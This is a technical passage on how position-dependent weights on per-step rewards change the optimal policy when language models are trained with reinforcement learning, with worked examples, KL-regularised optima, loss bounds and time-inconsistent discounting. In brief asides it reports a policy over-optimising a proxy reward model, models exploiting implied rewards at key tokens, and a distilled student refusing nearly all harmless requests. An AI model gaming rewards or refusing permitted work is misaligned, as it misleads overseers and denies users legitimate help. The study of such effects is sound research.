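# Position-dependent weights on per-step rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: their effect on the optimal policy

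## Steps, rewards, weights and the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of example texts. The model writes responses, a grader gives them numerical scores called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-reward responses more probable. Some graders score only the finished response, while others also score its parts. The designer can then make some parts count more than others by multiplying each part's reward by a weight that depends on its position, for instance to make late reasoning matter more than early reasoning. Such weights can make training easier, but they can also change which behaviour is optimal.

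Take a model that answers a question in three steps of reasoning. A grader scores each step between 0 and 1, and the designer multiplies the scores by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in that order. Two possible answers come out like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.85 |

Answer A starts well and gets worse, while answer B starts badly and recovers. Training favours A without the weights and B with them. The weights have changed the training objective, which is a mistake if the designer wanted to maximise the plain sum of rewards. If the designer mostly cared about where the reasoning ends up, the plain sum was a poor statement of that goal to begin with.

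In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rising weights of this kind to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters on reading comprehension and medical questions. They cut each chain of reasoning into steps of equal size and score each step by how much the reasoning up to that point raises the model's own probability of continuing along a reference solution, except for the last step, which gets the log-probability of the correct answer. The reward for the response is a weighted average of these scores, with weights that rise along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to give the model a "grace period" in which to analyse the problem and correct early missteps. They use this reward only when none of the responses sampled for a question is correct. Applying the standard sigmoid to the step number, as in their formula, gives weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for three steps. With these weights, answer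 A still scores higher than B, by 0.57 to 0.55, so rising weights do not always reverse a preference.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward for each action taken in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how text generation fits this model. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, called the prefix in this report. The action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), the policy is the language model, and the next state is the prefix with the new token appended. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the model starts from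 "The color of the sky", picks "is", which makes the next prefix "The color of the sky is", and then picks "blue". The prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The model's choices therefore affect the number of steps, which matters when rewards are summed over steps.

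Conversations and tool use call for a larger unit, the turn, which is one model output followed by feedback from a user, a tool or some other environment. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the whole history up to the newest query or tool output, and the action as the model's entire next response. The next state then includes feedback that the model did not choose, and the transition is random. A task with only one turn becomes a single decision, which *SeeUPO* (2026) identifies with the contextual bandit, the textbook problem of making one choice in a given situation.

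The token-level and turn-level descriptions can represent the same rewards. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) places the reward for a turn on the turn's last token, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same because an environment executes a command only once the command is complete. But the two descriptions count positions differently. A factor of 0.99 per step reduces a reward to 97% of its value after three turns, but to about 5% after the 300 tokens those turns might contain. A weight schedule therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether its steps are tokens, segments of reasoning or turns.

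Prefixes have one property that makes position weights fairly easy to reason about: a prefix contains its own length. In many control problems the state has no clock in it. The joint angles of a robot arm are the same at second 3 and at second 30, so a reward that changed with time would make the best action depend on something missing from the state. Text does not have this difficulty. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, note that the optimal policy of a process with a time limit generally varies with time, but that in text "the state contains the time information". One can count the tokens or turns in a prefix $s$ and look up the weight for that position, $w_{t(s)}$. The weighted reward is then

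$$r_w(s,a) = w_{t(s)}\, r(s,a),$$

which is simply another reward function on the same states and actions. No special theory of weights is necessary. There are two ordinary decision processes that differ only in their rewards, and one asks whether they have the same optimal policies.

In some designs, the context may not show which turn the model is in. Yang and colleagues describe agents that periodically replace their history with a summary, and reasoning methods that erase intermediate thoughts to free up space. *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework for agents, lets the designer summarise or reorganise feedback before it enters the next context. After such a step, the model may be unable to tell turn 4 from turn 14, in which case a weight based on turn number depends on information the model lacks. Writing the turn number into the context solves this problem.

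Weights that depend on the final length of the response create a different complication. Zhong and colleagues, for example, use a weighted average that divides by the sum of all the weights used, and that sum is unknown until the response ends. The average is still a function of the finished response, so one can treat it as a single reward given at the end.

### Rewards, returns and the two objectives

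An outcome reward is given once, for the finished response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward is given for an intermediate step. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) uses the same notation for both. With an outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero at every token but the last, while with process rewards it can be nonzero at each token that ends a reasoning step.

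What a process reward measures varies from system to system. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) it is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the prefix up to and including the step. This rates the whole prefix and not just the newest step, so that a good opening also raises the scores of the steps after it. (The same quantity can serve as a potential in potential-based shaping, a way of adding step rewards that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.)

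The return is the sum of rewards over a response, or from a given step onward. Many formulas include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once more for each further step of delay:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t .$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $T$ its number of steps. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma = 1$, so the return is a plain sum. A weight schedule is a list of numbers $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and the designer multiplies the reward at position $t$ by $w_t$. Discounting is the special case $w_t = \gamma^{t-1}$.

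With γ = 1 the unweighted objective and the weighted one are

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, r_t\Big].$$

The expectation is over prompts, the model's choices and, where there are several turns, the environment's replies. A policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy gets a higher value. By convention, $J$ stands for what the designer really cares about. As answers A and B showed, this assumption should be checked before blaming the weights for a departure from $J$.

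In a single-turn task, $J$ is the expected return of a response sampled from the policy. An optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the response with the highest return, or splits it in any way among responses that tie for the highest. Position-dependent weights change this optimum only if they change which responses have the highest return, and such a change can move all the probability to a different response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes trained models' tendency to settle on a few outcomes to this objective itself.

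### The optimum when departures from a reference model cost something

Many training objectives also contain a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the reference model's, multiplied by a coefficient β. For each prompt the KL-regularised objective is

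$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

and its unique maximum is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This holds because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus β times the divergence of π from $\pi^*$, and a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide; *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has the short proof. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same exponential form in work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

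In the weighted problem, the weighted return replaces $R$. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability and β is 0.1. A's plain return is 0.2 higher than B's, so the optimal policy writes A about 7.4 times as often as B ($e^{2}$). Under the weights 0.5, 1 and 1.5, B's return is 0.35 higher, and the optimal policy writes B about 33 times as often as A ($e^{3.5}$). With the sigmoid weights as plain multipliers, it writes A only 1.7 times as often as B. Weights can therefore change the optimal policy substantially without changing which response scores highest, whereas without the penalty the highest-scoring response would take all the probability.

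The formula also has a version for single tokens, which shows how a weight on a late step reaches early choices. Clavier and colleagues prove that the optimal probability of a token $a$ after a prefix $s$ is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(a|s)\exp(q(s,a)/\beta)$. With γ = 1 and $s'$ for the next prefix, the quantity $q$ satisfies

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_{\rm ref}(a'|s')\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(s',a')}{\beta}\Big),$$

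and the second term drops out when the response ends. Reading from the end backwards, each token's $q$ holds its own reward plus a soft maximum over everything that can follow. Doubling the weight on step 3 therefore alters the best choice at step 1 wherever that choice affects what step 3 can score.

This step-by-step version is the safe one for tasks with several turns. The formula for whole responses would tilt the probabilities of the model's own words and also those of the tool's or the user's replies, which the model doesn't control. Clavier and colleagues note that their results generally carry over to random transitions. The second term is then averaged over the possible next prefixes.

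### Advantages, PPO and GRPO

No training algorithm computes $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Algorithms sample responses and make small adjustments to the policy. The size and sign of each adjustment depend on the advantage, which measures how much better an action or response did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the corresponding tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

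Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts the remaining return from each prefix. At each step, PPO adds the reward to the critic's prediction for the next prefix and subtracts the critic's prediction for the current one. It combines these differences from a token's step onward into that token's advantage. PPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the response was sampled.

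Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their returns:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the standard form, as *AdaStep* (2026) describes it, this one number applies to every action in response $i$, so step scores affect the tokens only through the total. In a group of only answers A and B, the plain sums would give A +1 and B −1, and the weighted sums would give A −1 and B +1, whatever the size of the gap between the totals. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages its step scores into the reward for a whole run, and every step of the run then shares one advantage. The sigmoid weights of Zhong and colleagues also act only through the total, so they change which responses count as better than the rest of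 the group rather than making the model learn more from its late tokens.

The two algorithms also usually handle the KL penalty differently. According to Wang and colleagues, standard PPO training from human feedback subtracts the penalty from each token's reward before computing advantages, while GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term. Multiplying the combined PPO reward by $w_t$ therefore also multiplies the penalty coefficient β by $w_t$, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model wherever the weights are small. To weight only the reward, a designer has to apply $w_t$ before subtracting the penalty.

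### What is optimal, what training finds and what is measured

The optimal policy can be calculated from the objective alone, but a training run may produce a different policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rearranges the identity behind the closed form to show that a policy's KL-regularised objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the policy's divergence from $\pi^*$. We can't read this shortfall directly from a training curve because $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute.

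A trained policy can differ greatly from the optimal one. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with GRPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training often collapsed abruptly, especially with long reasoning, while PPO, which uses a critic, was more stable. The two algorithms differ in how they estimate advantages, so such a collapse is not evidence about which behaviour the reward makes optimal. Similarly, a weight schedule that stabilises training can improve the trained model without improving the objective.

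Evaluation after training uses another standard, because the reward is usually only a proxy for the real goal. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained policies against the first. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the first model's scores were too high.

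Zhong and colleagues evaluated their models by word overlap with the correct answer and by the verdicts of three judge models. When they replaced the sigmoid weights with a simple average, mean accuracy on the reading-comprehension set DROP fell from 70.7% to 68.0%, with one fixed random seed for all runs. This difference in measured performance could mean that the sigmoid weights moved the optimal policy closer to what the judge models accept, or that they barely moved it but made it easier for GRPO to approach.

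## Working out what a weight schedule does to the optimal policy

One can check on paper, before training, whether a weight schedule changes the optimal policy. The method is to list the responses that might plausibly be best, compute the return of each with and without the weights, and see whether the same response has the highest return both times.

### Comparing the two rankings

This example has two answers, again called A and B, whose scores differ slightly from those in the earlier example. It uses the sigmoid weights of Zhong and colleagues as plain multipliers.

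| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | | |
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.600 | 1.289 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.500 | 1.349 |

The sigmoid weights change the optimal answer from A to B. A earns 0.7 more than B on step 1, the same on step 2, and 0.6 less on step 3, so the difference in weighted return, A minus B, is $0.7w_1 - 0.6w_3$. B has the higher weighted return when $w_3$ is more than about 1.17 times $w_1$, and in the sigmoid schedule it is 1.30 times $w_1$. In the earlier example, A remained optimal under the same weights only because it also earned 0.1 more than B on step 2.

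There is a quicker test for schedules that rise with position. Let $\delta_t$ be A's score minus B's at step $t$, and let $\Delta_t$ be the sum of these differences from step $t$ to the end (if one answer is shorter, its missing steps count as zero). Rearranging the weighted sum gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\delta_t = w_1\Delta_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{T}(w_t - w_{t-1})\,\Delta_t .$$

When the weights are positive and never fall, no coefficient on the right-hand side is negative. So if A's remaining return is at least as high as B's at every step, no rising schedule can put B ahead. If B's remaining return is higher at some later step, a steep enough rise in the weights at that step will put B ahead. In the table, A leads by 0.1 over the whole answer but trails by 0.6 from step 2 onward, so a steep enough rise at step 2 will put B ahead. For falling weights, the same test applies to sums from step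 1 to step $t$.

Listing the candidates is harder than doing the arithmetic. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, give a small problem in which the list is complete. An agent on a grid commits to one of six targets, and more distant targets give their rewards later. Moghimi et al. compute each target's value under a discount factor of 0.8 and under hyperbolic weights, $1/(1+t)$. The undiscounted row below contains the expected rewards.

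| Weights | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Target 6 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| $0.8^t$ | 16.0 | 17.9 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| $1/(1+t)$ | 10.0 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1 |

Each row has a different optimum. The discount factor reverses the order of targets 1 and 5 but does not make target 1 the best, so comparing only those two targets would give the wrong optimum.

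With a language model, the list of candidate responses is never complete, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. One can sample responses from the reference model and add some by hand that are unusually short or long, or whose scores are concentrated at the start or the end. If any of them has a higher weighted return than the response with the highest unweighted sum, that response can't be optimal under the weights. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence, because the list may be missing a response that would change it.

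In tasks with several turns and partly random replies, we compare whole policies by their expected returns. Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward induction finds the optimum for any discount schedule when the number of steps has a known limit. We choose the best action for every possible prefix at the last turn, use the values of those actions to choose at the turn before, and so on back to the prompt. The factor linking the value at one step to the value at the next is $w_{t+1}/w_t$, which generally changes with $t$, so the best action can depend on the step number even when everything else is the same.

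### When the optimum stays the same

The simplest schedule that leaves the optimal policy unchanged gives every step the same positive weight. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study agents that may weight future rewards differently as they age, and note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ordering of policies.

Equal weights are also the only schedule that keeps the optimal policy the same as under the plain sum, whatever the rewards are. Lattimore and Hutter use an argument for a related theorem that shows why. If two positions have different weights, one can construct two responses, one rewarded only at the first position and the other only at the second, and choose the rewards so that weighting reverses their order. With the sigmoid weights, for example, a reward of 0.8 at step 1 beats a reward of 0.7 at step 3 on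 the plain sum, but the weighted values are 0.58 and 0.67. A designer who wants to use unequal weights without changing the optimum therefore has to know something about the rewards.

One helpful fact would be that the steps don't compete. If one response scores at least as high as all others at every step, it has the highest return under any positive weights. This rarely holds for graded reasoning, where a quick start may cost accuracy later, but it does hold in on-policy distillation. In this method a student model writes its own text, and a teacher model scores every token by how probable the teacher finds it compared with the student. The expected penalty at each prefix $s_t$ is the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, so the weighted objective is

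$$J_w(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm teacher}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Every term is zero when the student matches the teacher and a penalty otherwise, so matching the teacher is the best policy at every prefix for any positive weights. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes an implementation with a discount factor of zero, in which each token is penalized only for its own divergence and not for any that follows. The company calls factors above zero more mathematically correct but found no gain from them in practice. With ordinary step rewards, a discount factor of zero would make the model maximize immediate reward regardless of the consequences.

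The argument assumes that the student can match the teacher. A student too small to do so may have to match the teacher less closely at some positions to match it more closely at others, and in that case the weights affect which policy is optimal.

Objectives with the same optimum can also produce different models when training stops before reaching it. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) compares two such objectives, token-by-token distillation and distillation on whole sequences, where each token's update also depends on the divergence after it. The paper shows that the whole-sequence gradient favours tokens after which student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher would seldom choose those tokens, so the student tends to learn late positions first. In one experiment the teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests. A smaller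 student trained on whole sequences refused nearly all of them, while students trained token by token did not have this problem.

If the weights are unequal and no response is best at every step, the optimal policy stays the same only if the response with the highest unweighted return also has the highest weighted return. The larger that response's lead in unweighted return, the more uneven the weights can be without changing the optimal policy.

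### How much a changed optimum can cost

A bound covers the responses that nobody listed. Suppose no step reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value. Choose a positive constant $c$ and let

$$\varepsilon = r_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|w_t - c|,$$

where $T$ is the greatest number of steps allowed. For every response, the weighted return differs from $c$ times the plain return by at most ε. The same is true of the expected values, so $|J_w(\pi) - cJ(\pi)| \le \varepsilon$ for every policy. Now let $\pi^*$ maximise $J$ and $\pi_w$ maximise $J_w$. Then

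$$cJ(\pi_w) \;\ge\; J_w(\pi_w) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J_w(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; cJ(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi_w$ has the highest weighted value of all policies. Dividing by $c$ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_w) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{c}.$$

With the three sigmoid weights, scores of at most 1, and $c = 0.881$, ε is 0.22 and the bound on the loss is 0.50. The loss in the example is only 0.10, because training towards B yields a return of 1.5 instead of 1.6.

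Grader scores usually lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, which lets us halve the bound. Two policies' expected scores at any step then differ by at most $r_{\max}$, so the errors for $\pi^*$ and $\pi_w$ can't both reach their maximum size in opposite directions. The halved bound, $\varepsilon/c$, is 0.25 here, and some rewards reach it. For example, scores of (1, 0.25, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have plain sums of 1.25 and 1 but weighted sums of 0.951 and 0.953, so the weighted objective prefers the second and loses 0.25 in plain sum. The weights and the range of the scores alone therefore can't give a tighter guarantee.

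The best value of $c$ is the weighted median, the weight for which the weights below it and the weights above it add up to roughly the same total.

If the best response's return exceeds every other response's by more than the bound, the schedule can't change the optimum. In the example, A's lead of 0.10 is smaller than the bound of 0.25, so the returns have to be compared directly. For long responses, the bound is often too large to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 over 300 tokens, each scored between 0 and 1, even the best $c$ allows a loss of up to 172 out of a maximum return of 300. Weights that rise evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 give a smaller bound, but it still allows a loss of about 24% of the maximum return in a long response.

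These figures assume that scores vary over their full range from one response to another. If the scores of the serious candidates never differ by more than 0.1 at any step, 0.1 can replace $r_{\max}$ in the halved bound, which then applies only to those candidates.

### A KL penalty makes the size of the weights matter

With a KL penalty, one has to compare the probabilities that the optimal policy gives the responses, as well as their order. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1. Without weights, the optimal policy gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. With the sigmoid weights, B's total weighted reward is 0.06 higher than A's, and A's probability falls to 35%.

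With the penalty, even equal weights can change the optimal policy. If every weight is $c$, the exponent in the optimal policy becomes $cR/\beta$, which is equivalent to keeping the original return and changing the penalty coefficient to $\beta/c$. Doubling every reward raises A's share from 73% to 88%, and halving every reward lowers it to 62%.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the step-by-step equations for a closely related objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to a reference model. Multiplying the reward by $c$ in those equations again gives the optimal policy for the original reward with the strength of the randomness bonus divided by $c$. The paper's β is the reciprocal of that strength, so readers have to invert it when they carry formulas across.

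Multiplying all rewards by a large common factor can reduce the diversity of outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a task where outputs are either valid or invalid, any advantage in the share of valid outputs eventually outweighs closeness to the original model as β shrinks. The paper predicts that a model that can't represent the ideal spread of valid outputs will tend to collapse onto a few of them, because repeating one valid output is easy to learn. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so the prediction also applies to oversized weights.

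The average of the three sigmoid weights is 0.855. Equal weights of that size would put A's share at 70%, so nearly all of the fall from 73% to 35% comes from the schedule's unevenness. A designer can isolate the effect of the shape by dividing the weights by their average before training, which here gives A a share of 33%. GRPO already removes a common factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but basic PPO has no such step.

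The loss is again at most $2\varepsilon/c$ when we measure it on the unweighted objective with penalty coefficient $\beta/c$, which is the fair comparison.

### When the weights also multiply the penalty

If a weight multiplies PPO's combined reward, KL penalty included, the optimum takes a different form. Write $V_{t+1}(s')$ for the best weighted value obtainable after the next prefix $s'$, penalties included. The optimal token probabilities are then

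$$\pi^*(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\rm ref}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta} + \frac{V_{t+1}(s')}{w_t\,\beta}\Big).$$

The weight $w_t$ has cancelled from the immediate reward and divides the value of everything that follows. Nothing follows the last step, so the weight has no effect on the policy there. If all the weights are equal, the common factor also cancels from the future value, and the optimal policy is the same as without weights.

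A rising schedule weakens the penalty at the early steps, where the model chooses its approach. Suppose the model chooses between A and B at step 1 and the reference model allows only one continuation after each. The whole penalty then applies at step 1, where its coefficient is 0.073 instead of 0.1. The probability of choosing A drops to 31%, compared with 35% when the weights multiply only the rewards.

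Some designers deliberately vary the penalty by token, mostly in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Se-DPO* (2026) gives each position its own coefficient $\beta_t$, and a smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference model there. Ordinary DPO relies on the normalising constant $Z(x)$ being the same for both responses to a prompt, so that it cancels from the difference between their implied rewards. With separate coefficients, each prefix has its own normalising constant, and these generally don't cancel because the two responses pass through different prefixes.

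*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts token weights on the penalty while keeping a single reward for the whole response. The weights come from the model's attention when it judges the two responses, so they depend on content rather than position. The paper describes the true optimum as intractable and gives a closed-form solution that is only near-optimal. The usual short proof fails because a weighted sum of token log-probabilities is not, in general, the log-probability of a response. For weights that depend only on position, the token formula above is exact, but it still requires a sum over all continuations.

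Huang and colleagues tighten the penalty on the tokens they consider most important. They concede that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that a model is most likely to exploit the implied reward at those tokens because they dominate it. This gives some support to applying a weight schedule to the penalty as well as the reward, provided that the high weights fall on the steps most open to exploitation, which a schedule based on position alone can't guarantee.

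### Weighted sums and weighted averages

If all responses have the same number of steps, the weighted average that Zhong and colleagues use divides every return by the same number. This preserves their ranking but changes the balance between the return and the KL penalty. Dividing by 2.56, the total weight for three steps, has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.256, which raises A's share in the example from 35% to 44%.

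Summing scores instead of averaging them can change how responses of different lengths rank. Suppose a model has written one step with a score of 0.9 and can either stop or add a checking step with a score of 0.7. The extra step raises the plain sum from 0.9 to 1.6 but lowers the plain average from 0.9 to 0.8, and the sigmoid-weighted average to 0.79. A sum rises with every positive score and falls with every negative one, so it favours stopping early when scores are negative. An average rises only if the new step scores above the average so far, whether the scores are positive or negative.

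Both choices favor some episode lengths over others, so the designer has to decide whether another decent step is worth having. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) points out that averaging rewards is not a form of discounting. Averaging is equivalent to constant weights only when every episode has the same length.

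Averaging also makes a step's influence depend on how many steps the response has. Under the sigmoid schedule, the first step has 28.5% of the total weight in a three-step response, compared with 33.3% in a plain average. In a ten-step response it has 7.7%, compared with 10%. The weights are above 0.99 from step 5 onward, so in a long chain of reasoning the schedule discounts only the first few steps and is otherwise close to a plain average. The last step, which in this method carries the score for the correct answer, has 37% of the weight in a three-step response and about 10% in a ten-step response.

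### Plans that reverse partway through

All the weights so far belong to absolute positions, so step 3 has the weight $w_3$ whether the model is at the prompt or already at step 2. Under such a schedule, an optimal plan stays optimal as the model carries it out, because the rewards for the steps already written are fixed and the remaining rewards keep the weights they had when the plan was chosen. The rest of the plan may still be poor by the designer's unweighted objective.

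The alternative is to restart the weights at the model's current position, so that the next reward always gets $d(0)$ and the one after it $d(1)$. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has a reward of 0. The weights are hyperbolic, $d(k) = 1/(1+k)$. At the start the full plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the agent buys the membership. After the purchase the weights restart from $d(0)$, and exercising is now worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so the agent goes home with only the −1 from buying the membership. With weights fixed to absolute positions, the remaining plan would be worth $-8 + 10 = 2$, and the agent would exercise.

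Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when such reversals are impossible. Write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to the reward at step $t$. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t \ge k,$$

so that the later weights are a rescaled copy of the original ones. If the agent counts afresh, its weights at step 2 are $d(0), d(1), d(2), \dots$, while the original weights for the same rewards were $d(1), d(2), d(3), \dots$. One list can be a multiple of the other only if every weight is the same fraction of the one before it, which makes the schedule exponential, $d(k) \propto \gamma^k$. The ordinary discount factor therefore passes the test, and hyperbolic weights fail it.

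A fixed look-ahead fails too. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the next two rewards and can collect a prize at any time. The prize grows slightly each time the agent waits. At every step the agent prefers to wait and collect at the next step, so it never collects and its total reward is zero. An agent with a fixed final step would not have this problem, because its horizon gets closer with each step.

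The same thing can happen in language-model training if a designer scores each token by the rewards in a moving window after it, or by weights that fall non-exponentially with distance. The designer can avoid this by multiplying each reward once, by the weight for its absolute position, and adding the results. When there is a KL penalty, restarting exponential weights at step $k$ makes all later rewards larger by the same factor. By the argument about common factors, this weakens the penalty unless the penalty has the same discount.

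Changing the discount factor partway through also causes preference reversals. In an example from *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023), an agent chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward is better, since $0.95 \times 110 = 104.5$. If the factor drops to 0.75 one step later, the delayed reward is worth 82.5, and the agent switches to the earlier one. Gan and colleagues treat each step as a separate player with its own discount factor and look for an equilibrium among the players, which they prove is computationally very hard to find in general.

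Small inconsistencies in an agent's weights from one step to the next cause only limited loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter bound this loss, measured by the agent's original weights, in terms of the summed absolute differences between the weights it uses at successive steps. Rounding errors in an exponential schedule therefore can't seriously change the agent's behaviour.

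## Weighting the reward and weighting the update

The calculations so far assume that the weights multiply rewards. Many training methods instead compute the advantage from unweighted rewards and then multiply it by a number that depends on the token or turn. Papers call both "reward weighting", but the two have different effects on the optimal policy.

### Which index the weight carries

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO and GRPO, change the model's parameters θ roughly in proportion to

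$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,G_t, \qquad G_t=\sum_{k\ge t} r_k .$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more probable, and the return from step $t$ onward sets how far to move. A weight can enter this formula in two places:

$$\text{on the reward: } \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\sum_{k\ge t} w_k r_k, \qquad \text{on the update: } \sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\sum_{k\ge t} r_k .$$

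On the left, $w_3$ multiplies the reward at step 3, so it affects the update at steps 1, 2 and 3. On the right, it multiplies the update for the action at step 3 and affects only that step.

The first example in this report had answer A with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, answer B with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The numbers that multiply the gradient at each step are:

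| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no weights | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B, no weights | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| A, weights on rewards | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| B, weights on rewards | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| A, weights on update | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B, weights on update | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

If the model chooses between A and B at step 1, only the first column matters. Weighting the rewards makes B's number higher than A's, while weighting the update halves both numbers, so A's stays higher.

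When a paper doesn't write out the indices, one can check whether it applies the weight before or after subtracting the baseline. Weighting the rewards before the subtraction can change which responses score above the baseline, and therefore the sign of their advantages, while a positive weight applied to the advantage afterwards can't change its sign.

A method still weights rewards if it gives every token the same weighted total, as Zhong and colleagues do. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that if a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, that total is enough for an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. The total includes rewards from before step $t$, but these depend only on the prefix, so on average they add nothing to the update at step $t$.

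### When the unweighted optimum stays a resting point

Call a policy a resting point if the expected update there is zero, so that training has no tendency to leave it. To see what a weight on the update does to resting points, average over everything that can happen after a prefix $s$. The contribution of that prefix to the update is

$$d(s)\,w(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after it chooses $a$ there. The weight comes outside the sum because the prefix already fixes it when the model makes its choice.

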